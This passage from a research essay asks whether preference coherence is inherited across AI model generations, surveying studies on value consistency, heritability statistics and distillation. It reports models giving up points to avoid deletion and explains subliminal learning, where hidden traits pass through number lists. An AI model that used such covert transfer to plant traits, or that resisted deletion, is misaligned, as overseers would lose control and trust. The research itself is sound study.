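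A model counted as coherent in a category if its choices changed substantially as the stakes rose, either smoothly or in one clean switch. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and category passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restrictions on its capabilities was the only smooth one. In 26 combinations, the researchers found no trade-off.

Many of those 26 should not count as incoherent in the sense that matters for selection. A model that takes the three points whatever the penalty fits one stable ranking, with points at the top, and is following its instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored threats to its computing power but gave up points to avoid almost any risk of deletion, which is also a consistent set of priorities. The study's criteria require a model to care about particular penalties, so they test the content of its values rather than their coherence.

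The 22 combinations that the researchers classed as unstable are better evidence, because in many of them the model sometimes became more willing to accept a penalty as it got harsher. Some of these apparent reversals are probably due to chance. With 50 answers at each level, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of seven percentage points, enough to cause a small dip in a smooth curve.

Models look much more coherent when they choose investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (risk). They ran the models without reasoning and scored them on six requirements from economics, where 1 is a perfect score. All twelve scored 1.000 on monotonicity, meaning they favored portfolios with higher returns and lower risk. On transitivity, eleven scored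 between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857.

The models did much worse at ignoring irrelevant changes. When both options were the same portfolio, most models chose one label almost every time. This costs the investor nothing, but it shows how strongly position can affect a choice. The researchers also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives (a different requirement from the independence condition of expected utility theory), this addition should not change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single question, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

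This index is a poor guide to which model is more coherent because it depends on the absolute size of the change in the odds, which tends to be small for a model that barely distinguishes between portfolios. Buchanan and Foster estimate that Llama 3.1 8B responded least to differences in return and risk, and that Gemma 4 responded most. Adding the bad portfolio tended to change the strength of a model's preference more than which option it preferred. A model with this fault still has a fairly stable ranking and would be hard to exploit with a money pump.

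### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A different approach looks at a model's mistakes on tasks that have a right answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

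error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence here is variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes show no pattern scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy.

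This seems to conflict with the benefit of reasoning on the value ladders, but the two findings concern different comparisons. Hägele and colleagues sorted a model's answers to the same question by length and found that the longer half were less consistent but about as accurate. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a result of a model's confusion than a cause of it. Averaging many attempts also reduced variance, in proportion to the number of attempts.

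A model's incoherence score can rise even as its total error falls. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its incoherence score, the share of its error that comes from variance, is 25%. Its successor has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.03, so it makes far fewer mistakes and its answers vary less, yet its incoherence score is 60%. A critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes the same complaint using a more extreme example, in which both bias and variance are tiny. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure also combines kinds of inconsistency that have different causes and need different fixes.

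Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure was always meant to be separate from the overall error rate. He also argued that leading developers work very hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides between bias and variance. If he is right, selection should affect this kind of coherence only indirectly. Customers notice how often a model fails and perhaps how unpredictable it is, but they are unlikely to notice what fraction of its failures are unpredictable.

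### Why the tests disagree

The studies use "coherence" for several different properties, which explains some of their disagreement. For example, a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still make scattered errors in a long programming task. But even tests of the same property, transitivity, give different results, largely because researchers combine a model's answers in different ways.

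Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using scenarios that covered seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. They repeated this at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. The model's majority choices formed a consistent ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8. Only 13 sets passed a looser test, which allows a model to switch between several rankings as long as each one is transitive.

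The researchers compared the two presentation orders for each model and severity level, and reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. When they averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with similar principles at the top and bottom. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets, so it was a product of the averaging.

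Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders of the options, and Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position before they scored transitivity. These adjustments are sensible for measuring what a model prefers apart from any effect of position. They are less suitable for measuring whether a rival or a customer would run into inconsistencies, because in real use the options appear in only one order.

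The result of 36 consistent rankings out of 60 is not far from a cycle rate below 1%, because seven principles form 35 triples and a single cycle among them rules out a consistent ranking. A model with cycles in 1% of its triples could therefore fail on as many as 35% of such sets. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking about once in 400 tries, so 36 out of 60 is evidence of a lot of structure. The same arithmetic applies to the value ladders, where one bad step makes the whole curve fail.

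Researchers also differ over what to treat as noise. In a random-utility model, every inconsistency is random variation around one true ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption directly. If a language model chooses a kayak over a mug 76% of the time and a mug over a pencil 76% of the time, and the noise is the same for every item, it should choose a kayak over a pencil at least 76% of the time. Every language model tested broke this rule more often than chance would explain, on every dataset. The violations may be small, and a fitted model that allows more noise for some outcomes than for others, like the one in *Utility Engineering*, could account for some of them. Still, some of what looks like noise is probably a language model switching between different rankings.

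Wasson and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, tested models without reasoning. Customers often use models with reasoning on, so these results may understate the coherence of the products that compete.

### How much variation is left for selection

Customers cannot favor more coherent models, however much they value coherence, if every model on the market scores nearly the same. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure of fitting utilities and predicting choices with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Average accuracy ranged from 93.4% to 95.6% across the models. Even if every customer chose the top-scoring model, the selection differential would be only 1.2 percentage points.

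Models differ much more on the value ladders. The 15 configurations of finished models (excluding one that was only pretrained) ranged from 25.3% to 80.1%. Keeping only the best would give a selection differential of about 17 points. The two scales are not directly comparable, but it matters a great deal which is closer to what customers experience.

Near-perfect scores may mean that training has already removed nearly all incoherence of that kind, leaving little for selection to reduce, or that the test is too easy. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives a reason to suspect the second explanation. In a test of choices between short-term and long-term rewards, the large commercial models scored 95% to 100%, while most small open models scored below 50%. But the Claude models reached 100% with a crude rule, taking the short-term option whenever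 the delay was under ten years. At longer delays, where the rule no longer helped, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied on the order of the options.

This test also shows that variation across all models can be a poor guide to variation among competitors. A much smaller model's poor score doesn't help a company choose between two leading models. Direct rivals did differ on the value ladders. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 scored 21.5 points higher than GPT-5.4 Standard, although Opus's flat curves make the size of that gap doubtful.

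Some of the variation in scores comes from how a single model is set up. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score by 33 points without changing its weights. A customer unhappy with a model's consistency may be able to fix it by changing a setting, and would then have less reason to switch to another company. Researchers comparing parent models with their successors would also have to use the same setting for both, or a change in the default could look like a change in what the successors inherited.

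Forced choices may also exaggerate how consistently a model acts. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. Llama 3.1 8B did so only 36.6% of the time. Larger models did better, so models may differ more in what they do than in how they answer questions with two options.

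### How measurement noise hides heritability

Even when models really differ in coherence, a noisy test makes the differences look less heritable than they are. Each parent's measured score is its true coherence plus random error from the choice of questions and the variation in the model's answers. These errors spread out the parents' scores but don't predict their successors' scores, so they lower the heritability estimate, which is the slope of the line relating successors' scores to their parents' scores.

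The share of the variance in measured scores that reflects true differences is called the test's reliability. As long as the errors in parents' scores are unrelated to their true coherence and to their successors' scores,

observed slope = true slope × reliability

Suppose the variance of true coherence among parent models is 60 and the variance of the errors is 40. The measured scores then have a variance of 100, and the reliability is 0.6. If the true slope is 0.5, the covariance between parents and successors is 0.5 × 60 = 30. Dividing this by the measured variance of 100 gives a slope of 0.30. A researcher who knew the reliability could divide 0.30 by 0.6 to recover the true slope of 0.5.

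Errors in the successors' scores are less harmful. They scatter the points above and below the line, which makes the slope less certain but does not bias it. *The impact of self-report inaccuracy in the UK Biobank* reports the same pattern in human genetics. When researchers replaced people's single answers about traits such as childhood height with averages of repeated answers, the estimated effects of genetic variants stayed the same but became more precise.

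Biologists take noise in heritability estimates seriously because it can change them a lot. *Estimating Heritabilities and Genetic Correlations* compares two methods on data from wild birds. One used each bird's average measurement, and the other also counted the variation between repeated measurements of the same bird. The second method gave lower heritabilities for every trait, by more than 40% for bill width, partly because it included this extra variation.

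Whether to correct the slope depends on how models are selected. If developers choose between models using the same noisy test, some models win by luck. A measured advantage of 10 points then represents a true advantage of about 6, and successors inherit half of that, or 3 points, as the uncorrected slope of 0.30 predicts. But if customers respond to a model's true coherence over months of use, a 10-point advantage among the models they keep is real, and successors should inherit 5 points of it. The uncorrected slope then underestimates how much selection can raise coherence.

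To make the correction, a researcher needs to know the score's reliability, which is hard to measure. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a common technique, resampling, on a coherence score based on 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts. It recalculates the score on 1,000 random resamples of the items to show how much the score depends on the particular items used. Resampling cannot reveal errors that affect every item alike, such as those caused by the wording of the question or the format of the answer.

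Errors that parents and successors share cause the opposite problem. If a model and its successor both tend to choose the first option, a badly designed test will bias both scores in the same direction. In the example above, if half of the error variance carried over, the covariance would rise from 30 to 50 and the observed slope would be 0.50. That happens to be the true value, but correcting it for reliability would give 0.83. Testing parents and successors on different questions, with the options in both orders, would remove some of this shared error.

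## What carries over when a model is retrained from scratch

A model pretrained from new random weights can inherit coherence only through what its developer reuses: data, code, reward signals, written specifications, tests and staff.

A toy experiment in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) shows that code alone can be enough for a simple kind of heredity. Each model writes a program that builds the next model when run. The researchers sampled 20 programs from each of three generations, and 14 or 15 in each batch were exact copies. All the miscopied programs failed, because nearly any typo breaks a short piece of code. The researchers then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which are copied but never run. One model miscopied "ever" as "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same typo, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

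A typo in a code comment has no effect on a model's behavior, and frontier developers rewrite much of their training recipe between generations. Whether coherence carries over depends on which parts of the recipe produce it.

### What each part of the recipe could carry

Training data could carry over both value content and coherence, and developers probably reuse a lot of it. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, published less than three months apart, describe the data in almost the same words. Both list public text from the internet, other public and private datasets, and text that other models wrote (a separate route of inheritance).

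Some evidence suggests that inconsistency comes from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies 32 cognitive biases in language models. One is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. Such a model is incoherent because its preference depends on the wording.

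The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each three times on each of two sets of instruction data, which are sample requests with good answers. The resulting models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained base than when they shared instruction data. On a measure of how cleanly the models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and grouping at random 0.014. Even the groups based on pretrained model overlapped heavily. The two base models also differ in size and architecture, so their pretraining data may not explain the difference in biases.

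Code and architecture contain no preferences, so they are unlikely to pass specific values on to a retrained model. They could affect its coherence, for example by making it more or less sensitive to the order in which options are presented.

Reward signals are scores that rate a model's answers during post-training, so they carry value content by design. They could carry coherence too. A grader that always ranks outcomes the same way pushes every model it trains toward a single ranking, whatever that ranking is. Human raters who disagree, or a grading model with circular preferences, may push a model toward several rankings at once. A developer that keeps its graders would reproduce either effect in the next model.

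Written specifications mostly carry over the content of a model's values. Anthropic trains its Claude models toward the values in a document it calls a constitution. Anthropic investigated why Mythos Preview so often expressed uncertainty about its own experiences, using a method that estimates which training examples most influenced an answer. The method often identified training data about that subject. A specification can improve coherence only where it settles what to do when two principles conflict, and successor models may still respond differently to the same rule. Sonnet 5 was the first Claude model to criticize the constitution for requiring it to obey certain absolute limits even when it considers them unethical.

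Test suites affect a model indirectly, by influencing which candidates a developer releases and which faults it fixes. They therefore help preserve coherence only if they measure it. Anthropic measures how consistent its models' stated preferences are, but it does so as part of assessing the models' welfare.

Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which odd results in a training run are worth worrying about. What they know could preserve either kind of trait. Employees who change companies take this knowledge with them, which makes rival lineages more alike.

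### Differences that come from chance

Two training runs can follow the same recipe and still produce different models. The random seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. The next run uses a new seed, so the effects of the old seed are not heritable.

Seeds therefore limit heritability even if every developer reuses its recipe unchanged. If differences between recipes give coherence scores a variance of V_R, and seeds add a variance of V_S, then

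highest possible slope = V_R / (V_R + V_S)

With a standard deviation of 8 points between recipes and 4 points between seeds, the limit is 64 / (64 + 16) = 0.8. If seeds caused as much variation as recipes, the limit would be 0.5.

Seeds also affect what a developer gains by choosing the best of several runs. In the earlier example, B's new model scored 0.50 and might have been the best of ten runs that averaged 0.43. If those runs differed only in their seeds, repeating the recipe would again give about 0.43 on average, and the developer would have to repeat it many times to reach 0.50 again.

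Itzhak and colleagues found that the random seed used in fine-tuning had a modest effect. Bias scores varied slightly more across three seeds than did scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some biases were almost absent with one seed and much stronger with another. The researchers also averaged the bias scores from the three runs that used each model's original instruction data and compared them with the publicly released version's scores. Across the biases, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which is only moderate agreement for nearly the same training recipe. Some of the difference must come from the researchers' fine-tuning method, which needed less compute than the original, and, for T5, from their using only 350,000 of 15 million training examples.

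All the runs for a given base model began from the same pretrained weights, because pretraining a large model repeatedly costs too much. A model retrained from scratch gets a new seed for pretraining as well, so chance could matter more. How much the pretraining seed affects coherence is unknown.

### How much successive models resemble each other

Researchers know more about how closely successive models resemble each other in personality and values than in coherence. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) measured 40 traits in three families of models. Each model answered 500 prompts from real users, and another AI model judged whether that answer or GPT-4o's showed more of each trait. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means about as much of the trait as GPT-4o. The table gives three of the traits, with the models in order of release.

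| Trait | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.3 (Chat versions) | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italics | 0.69, −0.50, −0.43 | −0.42, 0.11, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.71, 0.65, 0.68 |
| Verbosity | 0.23, −0.85, −0.58 | −0.26, 0.09, −0.04, 0.09 | 0.74, 0.38, 0.59 |
| Politeness | 0.18, −0.28, −0.23 | −0.22, −0.10, −0.23, −0.15 | 0.47, −0.18, −0.07 |

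For each trait, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two models in a family. Across all 40 traits, this difference averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. The ChatGPT models changed more even though they were released closer together. The 0.26 also excludes the earlier switch from GPT-4o, whose personality many users missed.

The changes were more uneven than the averages suggest. GPT-5.1 reversed GPT-5's tendency toward long, heavily formatted answers, but GPT-5.3 stayed fairly close to GPT-5.1. Gemini lost most of its extra politeness in one step. None of the 40 traits is coherence, and most are matters of style, which a developer can change on purpose.

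Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares the content of the values that Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 express. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations, divided equally among the three models, and used Claude to label which of 339 values each reply expressed. They then reduced the labels to four scales, such as deference versus caution, and adjusted for differences in what users asked about and how they asked. The models' averages were at most 0.24 standard deviations from the overall mean, which is small compared with the variation between conversations.

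On two of the four scales, deference to caution and depth to brevity, Opus 4.6 was much closer to Sonnet 4.6, a different product from the same generation, than to its successor, Opus 4.7. On the first scale, Opus 4.6 leaned toward deference by 0.09 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 by 0.14, while Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution by 0.24. A model's product line may therefore be a poor guide to which models it descends from. Anthropic has not yet traced these differences to particular training decisions.

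The system cards suggest that core values persist while other preferences change. Anthropic had four Claude models repeatedly choose between two tasks drawn from a set of 3,600. All four ranked requests to harass or sabotage people lowest. Their favorites varied more. Haiku 4.5 tended to prefer debugging and proofs, while Mythos Preview tended to prefer philosophy and invented languages. In later tests, Sonnet 5 shared this aversion to harm but, unlike earlier models, did not avoid tasks that came with insults.

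Mythos Preview's card also includes a measure close to coherence. Anthropic asked models to choose between improvements to their own circumstances and being helpful or avoiding harm. It asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and order, and counted how often a model disagreed with its own most common answer. Every model did so less than 24% of the time. Newer models were the most consistent, and Mythos Preview's rate was only 8%. The trend did not continue on a different test, which compared the opinions models expressed in repeated interviews. Sonnet 5 was slightly less consistent on that test than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which are both older. Even a steady rise in consistency would not have shown inheritance, since improvements in Anthropic's training could explain it.

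A much larger study appears to show models becoming more coherent over the generations. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 survey-style queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on ten scales of human values. They report that the answers form progressively tighter clusters from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They call this convergence, meaning that each model agrees more with itself, not that successive models agree with one another. They found that successive releases in a family had different value profiles.

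The spread of models' answers has not narrowed steadily from one generation to the next. The study's measure of spread is 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.116 for GPT-4o, 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.150 for GPT-5. Much of the narrowing since GPT-2 may be due to instruction tuning, which GPT-2 never had and which Zhang and colleagues found narrows the spread by itself. A narrow spread is also an imperfect sign of coherence, because the queries covered 625 scenarios and a sensible model might answer differently in different ones.

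Abilities do not always carry over. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (Lee and Wang, 2026) tested how well three releases of Meta's Llama could imitate real survey respondents. The newest did worst on two of the three main measures.

### Shared data and shared recipes

Unrelated models often have such similar values that resemblance between a model and its successor is weak evidence of inheritance. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models from different companies and countries 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The values behind their decisions correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the preferences Mazeika and colleagues measured also converge across model families. Shared training text and similar aims could produce this agreement in models with no common ancestor.

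A company's successive models can resemble each other because they share a recipe. If one company always checks its models for contradictions and another never does, a line fitted to successors' coherence against their parents', using models from both companies, will slope upward. That counts as inheritance if the recipe is the parent, but it doesn't mean a new improvement would last. If one of the second company's models happened to be unusually coherent, its successor would probably fall back to the company's usual level. Selection could then raise average coherence only until the most coherent company had the whole market.

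*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of developers from those of individual models. The study had 18 models from six developers fill in blanks in short passages, then scored them on 18 scales. Fourteen of the scales measured faults, such as flattery or overconfidence, and the five developers with complete results ranked similarly on most of these. Anthropic's models had the fewest or second-fewest faults on 13 scales, and Meta's had the most on 10. On three other scales, which measured how a model leaned on contested topics, the developers had no consistent order, but three scales are too few to rule one out.

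Bosnjakovic also divided the standard deviation of developers' averages by the standard deviation among models from the same developer, and found ratios from 0.84 to 2.09. Each developer had about three models, so chance alone would produce a ratio of about 1/√3, or 0.58. Allowing for that, persistent differences between developers account for very roughly a quarter to four-fifths of the variance, depending on the scale. If coherence behaved the same way, and everything else about a model varied independently between generations, the parent-successor slope would be in the same range.

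The study did not measure coherence, so that range is not an estimate for it. The differences between developers may also reflect model size. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, accounts for much of Meta's poor results, and leaving it out moves Meta from last to third on two scales. Newer models from four of the developers were less prone to flattery than older ones, and a researcher who ignored that common trend could mistake it for inheritance from one model to the next.

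*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) separates the effects of family and generation more deliberately. It compares a large current model, a smaller current model and a large older model from each of four families on questions from cognitive psychology. It estimates the effects of generation and size after allowing for family, and finds meaningful differences between families. But with one older model per family, it has only four parent-successor pairs.

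### Measuring the heritability of coherence

No published study appears to have regressed the coherence of successors on that of their parents. To do so, a researcher would give the same test, with the same settings, to many models and their successors, and fit the equation

z′ = a + bz + (release period) + error

Here z is the parent's score, z′ is the successor's and b is the heritability. The term for release period removes progress that all developers share. Adding a term for each developer would narrow the question to whether a model that is more coherent than its developer's usual standard has a successor that is too.

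Findeis and colleagues published scores for three model families, but these contain only seven pairs of successive models, which is too small a sample to establish much. The table gives the slopes for the three traits above, without a term for release period.

| Trait | Slope, all seven pairs | 95% interval | Slope within developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italics | 0.38 | −0.58 to 1.35 | 0.05 |
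| Verbosity | 0.51 | −0.48 to 1.51 | −0.29 |
| Politeness | −0.09 | −0.39 to 0.20 | −0.17 |

For formatting and verbosity, the data are compatible with both no inheritance and perfect inheritance. Both slopes fall to around zero or below when the comparison is limited to models from the same developer, so most of the apparent inheritance came from lasting differences between companies. These within-developer slopes are even less reliable, because series of only two or three pairs bias them downward.

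A study of coherence could include more models, but not many more. If eight developers each had four generations of a flagship model that researchers could still test, that would give 24 pairs of successive generations. Smaller versions of the same models would add to the count, but they wouldn't be independent evidence if they shared a training recipe and a release date. Companies also retire old models, and outsiders can then no longer test them.

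The following would be a typical 95% interval if the true slope were 0.5, scores varied as much among successors as among parents, and the test had no noise.

| Number of independent pairs | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.21 to 1.21 |
| 24 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

Twenty-four pairs might be just enough to show that coherence is heritable, but not whether it is slightly or almost completely heritable. Noise in the test adds to this uncertainty: with a reliability of 0.6, the interval after correcting for noise would be roughly −0.2 to 1.2. It would be wider still because pairs from the same developer are not independent.

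The method in *Machine individuality* (2026) could help estimate the noise. Models repeatedly rated words on scales such as how strongly a word relates to one of the senses. The analysis divides the variation in ratings into four parts: differences between words that all models agree on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular response to each word, and random variation between repeats. A study of coherence could add terms for the developer and the random seed.

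The value ladders would be a better test than fitted rankings, because recent models' scores on the rankings are too similar to give a precise slope.

Training small models for the purpose is probably the most practical way to get hundreds of pairs. Researchers could write many recipes, train several models from each with different seeds, revise the recipes as a developer would, and train the successors from scratch. They could also swap one component at a time between lineages, as Itzhak and colleagues did with instruction data. Biologists similarly move eggs between nests to find out whether chicks take after the parents that laid them or the ones that raised them. Swapping graders or pretraining data would show which part of a recipe passes coherence on to successors, at least in small models.

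## What carries over through distillation and model-written data

Even a model that starts from random weights can learn directly from an existing one through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

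### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, the developer sends the teacher many prompts and saves the answers. The student learns to predict these answers as it would predict ordinary text in pretraining, by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

A saved answer contains what the teacher wrote but not what it almost wrote. Say the teacher is continuing a list of numbers and gives 4 a probability of 70% and 7 a probability of 30%. Any one answer contains either a 4 or a 7, so the student needs many answers to pick up the ratio. A developer that owns the teacher can train the student on the probabilities themselves, for example by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

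D = Σ pₛ log(pₛ / pₜ)

Here pₛ and pₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for a token, and the sum covers every possible token. If the student gives 4 and 7 equal probabilities, D is 0.087, and it falls to zero once the student matches the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probabilities. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that developers increasingly use this method in post-training.

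A student model can pick up its teacher's attitudes along with its skills. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained teachers either to accept harm or to avoid it. Two versions of one teacher differed by only half a point on a test of general knowledge, but one scored 0.25 on harm avoidance and the other 0.56. Their students shifted in the same directions. Even after the same alignment training, the student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less than the student of an ordinary teacher.

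Distillation rarely copies the teacher completely, though. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that a student can perform well and still differ substantially from its teacher in the probabilities it assigns. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. However, the distilled models leaked private information less often.

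A student model trained on polite answers predictably becomes polite. More surprisingly, a student can also acquire traits never mentioned in its training data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports a mild case. Researchers gave teacher models particular value preferences, then distilled them into students using only test questions that contained no opinions. All three students still moved toward their teachers' values.

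### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues found a much purer case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, they told a teacher model that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers. In a later version of the experiment, described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues typically gave the teacher five numbers, such as 192 and 437, and asked for up to ten more.

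A filter discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the right format. This removed 23% to 38% of the answers, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Cloud's team kept 10,000 of the remaining answers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them, without the instruction about owls. When they asked this student for its favorite animal in 50 different ways, it named owls far more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

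In these experiments, the trait passed on only if the teacher and student came from the same base model or from models that behaved alike. Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change in its weights, Δ, and the matrix J describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this is also the direction in which the teacher moved, multiply it by Δ:

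Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, only toward them or at right angles to that direction. A student with a different base has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give a more concrete explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behavior in some direction. They measured the average shift that the instruction to love an animal caused in the teacher's activations, and found that training on the numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than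 half of its new preference, and removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

Their account also predicts which preferences students will acquire. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to an untrained model never made it name those animals, and students trained on numbers did not acquire those preferences either.

The numbers contain more information than students usually pick up. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that, with enough data, no other system prompt predicts the teacher's numbers as well as the one it had. Their method of searching for this prompt found one that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It sometimes succeeded with numbers that had not changed a student. Some models that had seemed immune acquired the preference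 when they changed which weights they trained. A student can therefore fail to inherit a trait because of how the developer trains it, even if the teacher's outputs contain the trait.

Students may also inherit something close to the teacher's trait rather than the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher's preference changed a student's probability of naming each of 30 cities, animals or colors. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than that of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite, and in 508 cases that answer came from the same group as the favorite, such as a similar color.

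### Is it an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most researchers who study the effect fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ frozen and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

In LoRA, B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the update, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the update can take. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased, and vanished when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the transfer was a fragile side effect of LoRA.

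Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect, so the transfer depended on the number of different examples.

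These results are best cases, because Feng and colleagues report each setting at the learning rate that gave the most transfer. But a developer with a very large set of model-written data could get the effect without using LoRA or intending any transfer.

Nief and colleagues were right that the effect depends on context. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using the default system prompt of Alibaba's Qwen models. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt but in 13% without it.

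The requirement for a shared base is also less strict than it first seemed. Tang and colleagues trained small Pythia student models on numbers generated by teachers that differed from them in various ways. The table shows how many students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did, and how much more probability those students gave the animal than their matched controls did.

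| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can pass between different models through numbers alone, but only weakly. Transfer was more reliable with on-policy distillation, where a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of that transfer was visible in the teacher's probabilities, which were higher for animal names even where the text never used one. When Tang and colleagues excluded those names from training, transfer fell sharply.

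The direction of transfer also matters. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference on to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Commercial distillation usually goes from large models to small ones, so it may transmit less of this kind of trait than experiments with identical models suggest.

### Ten generations of owls

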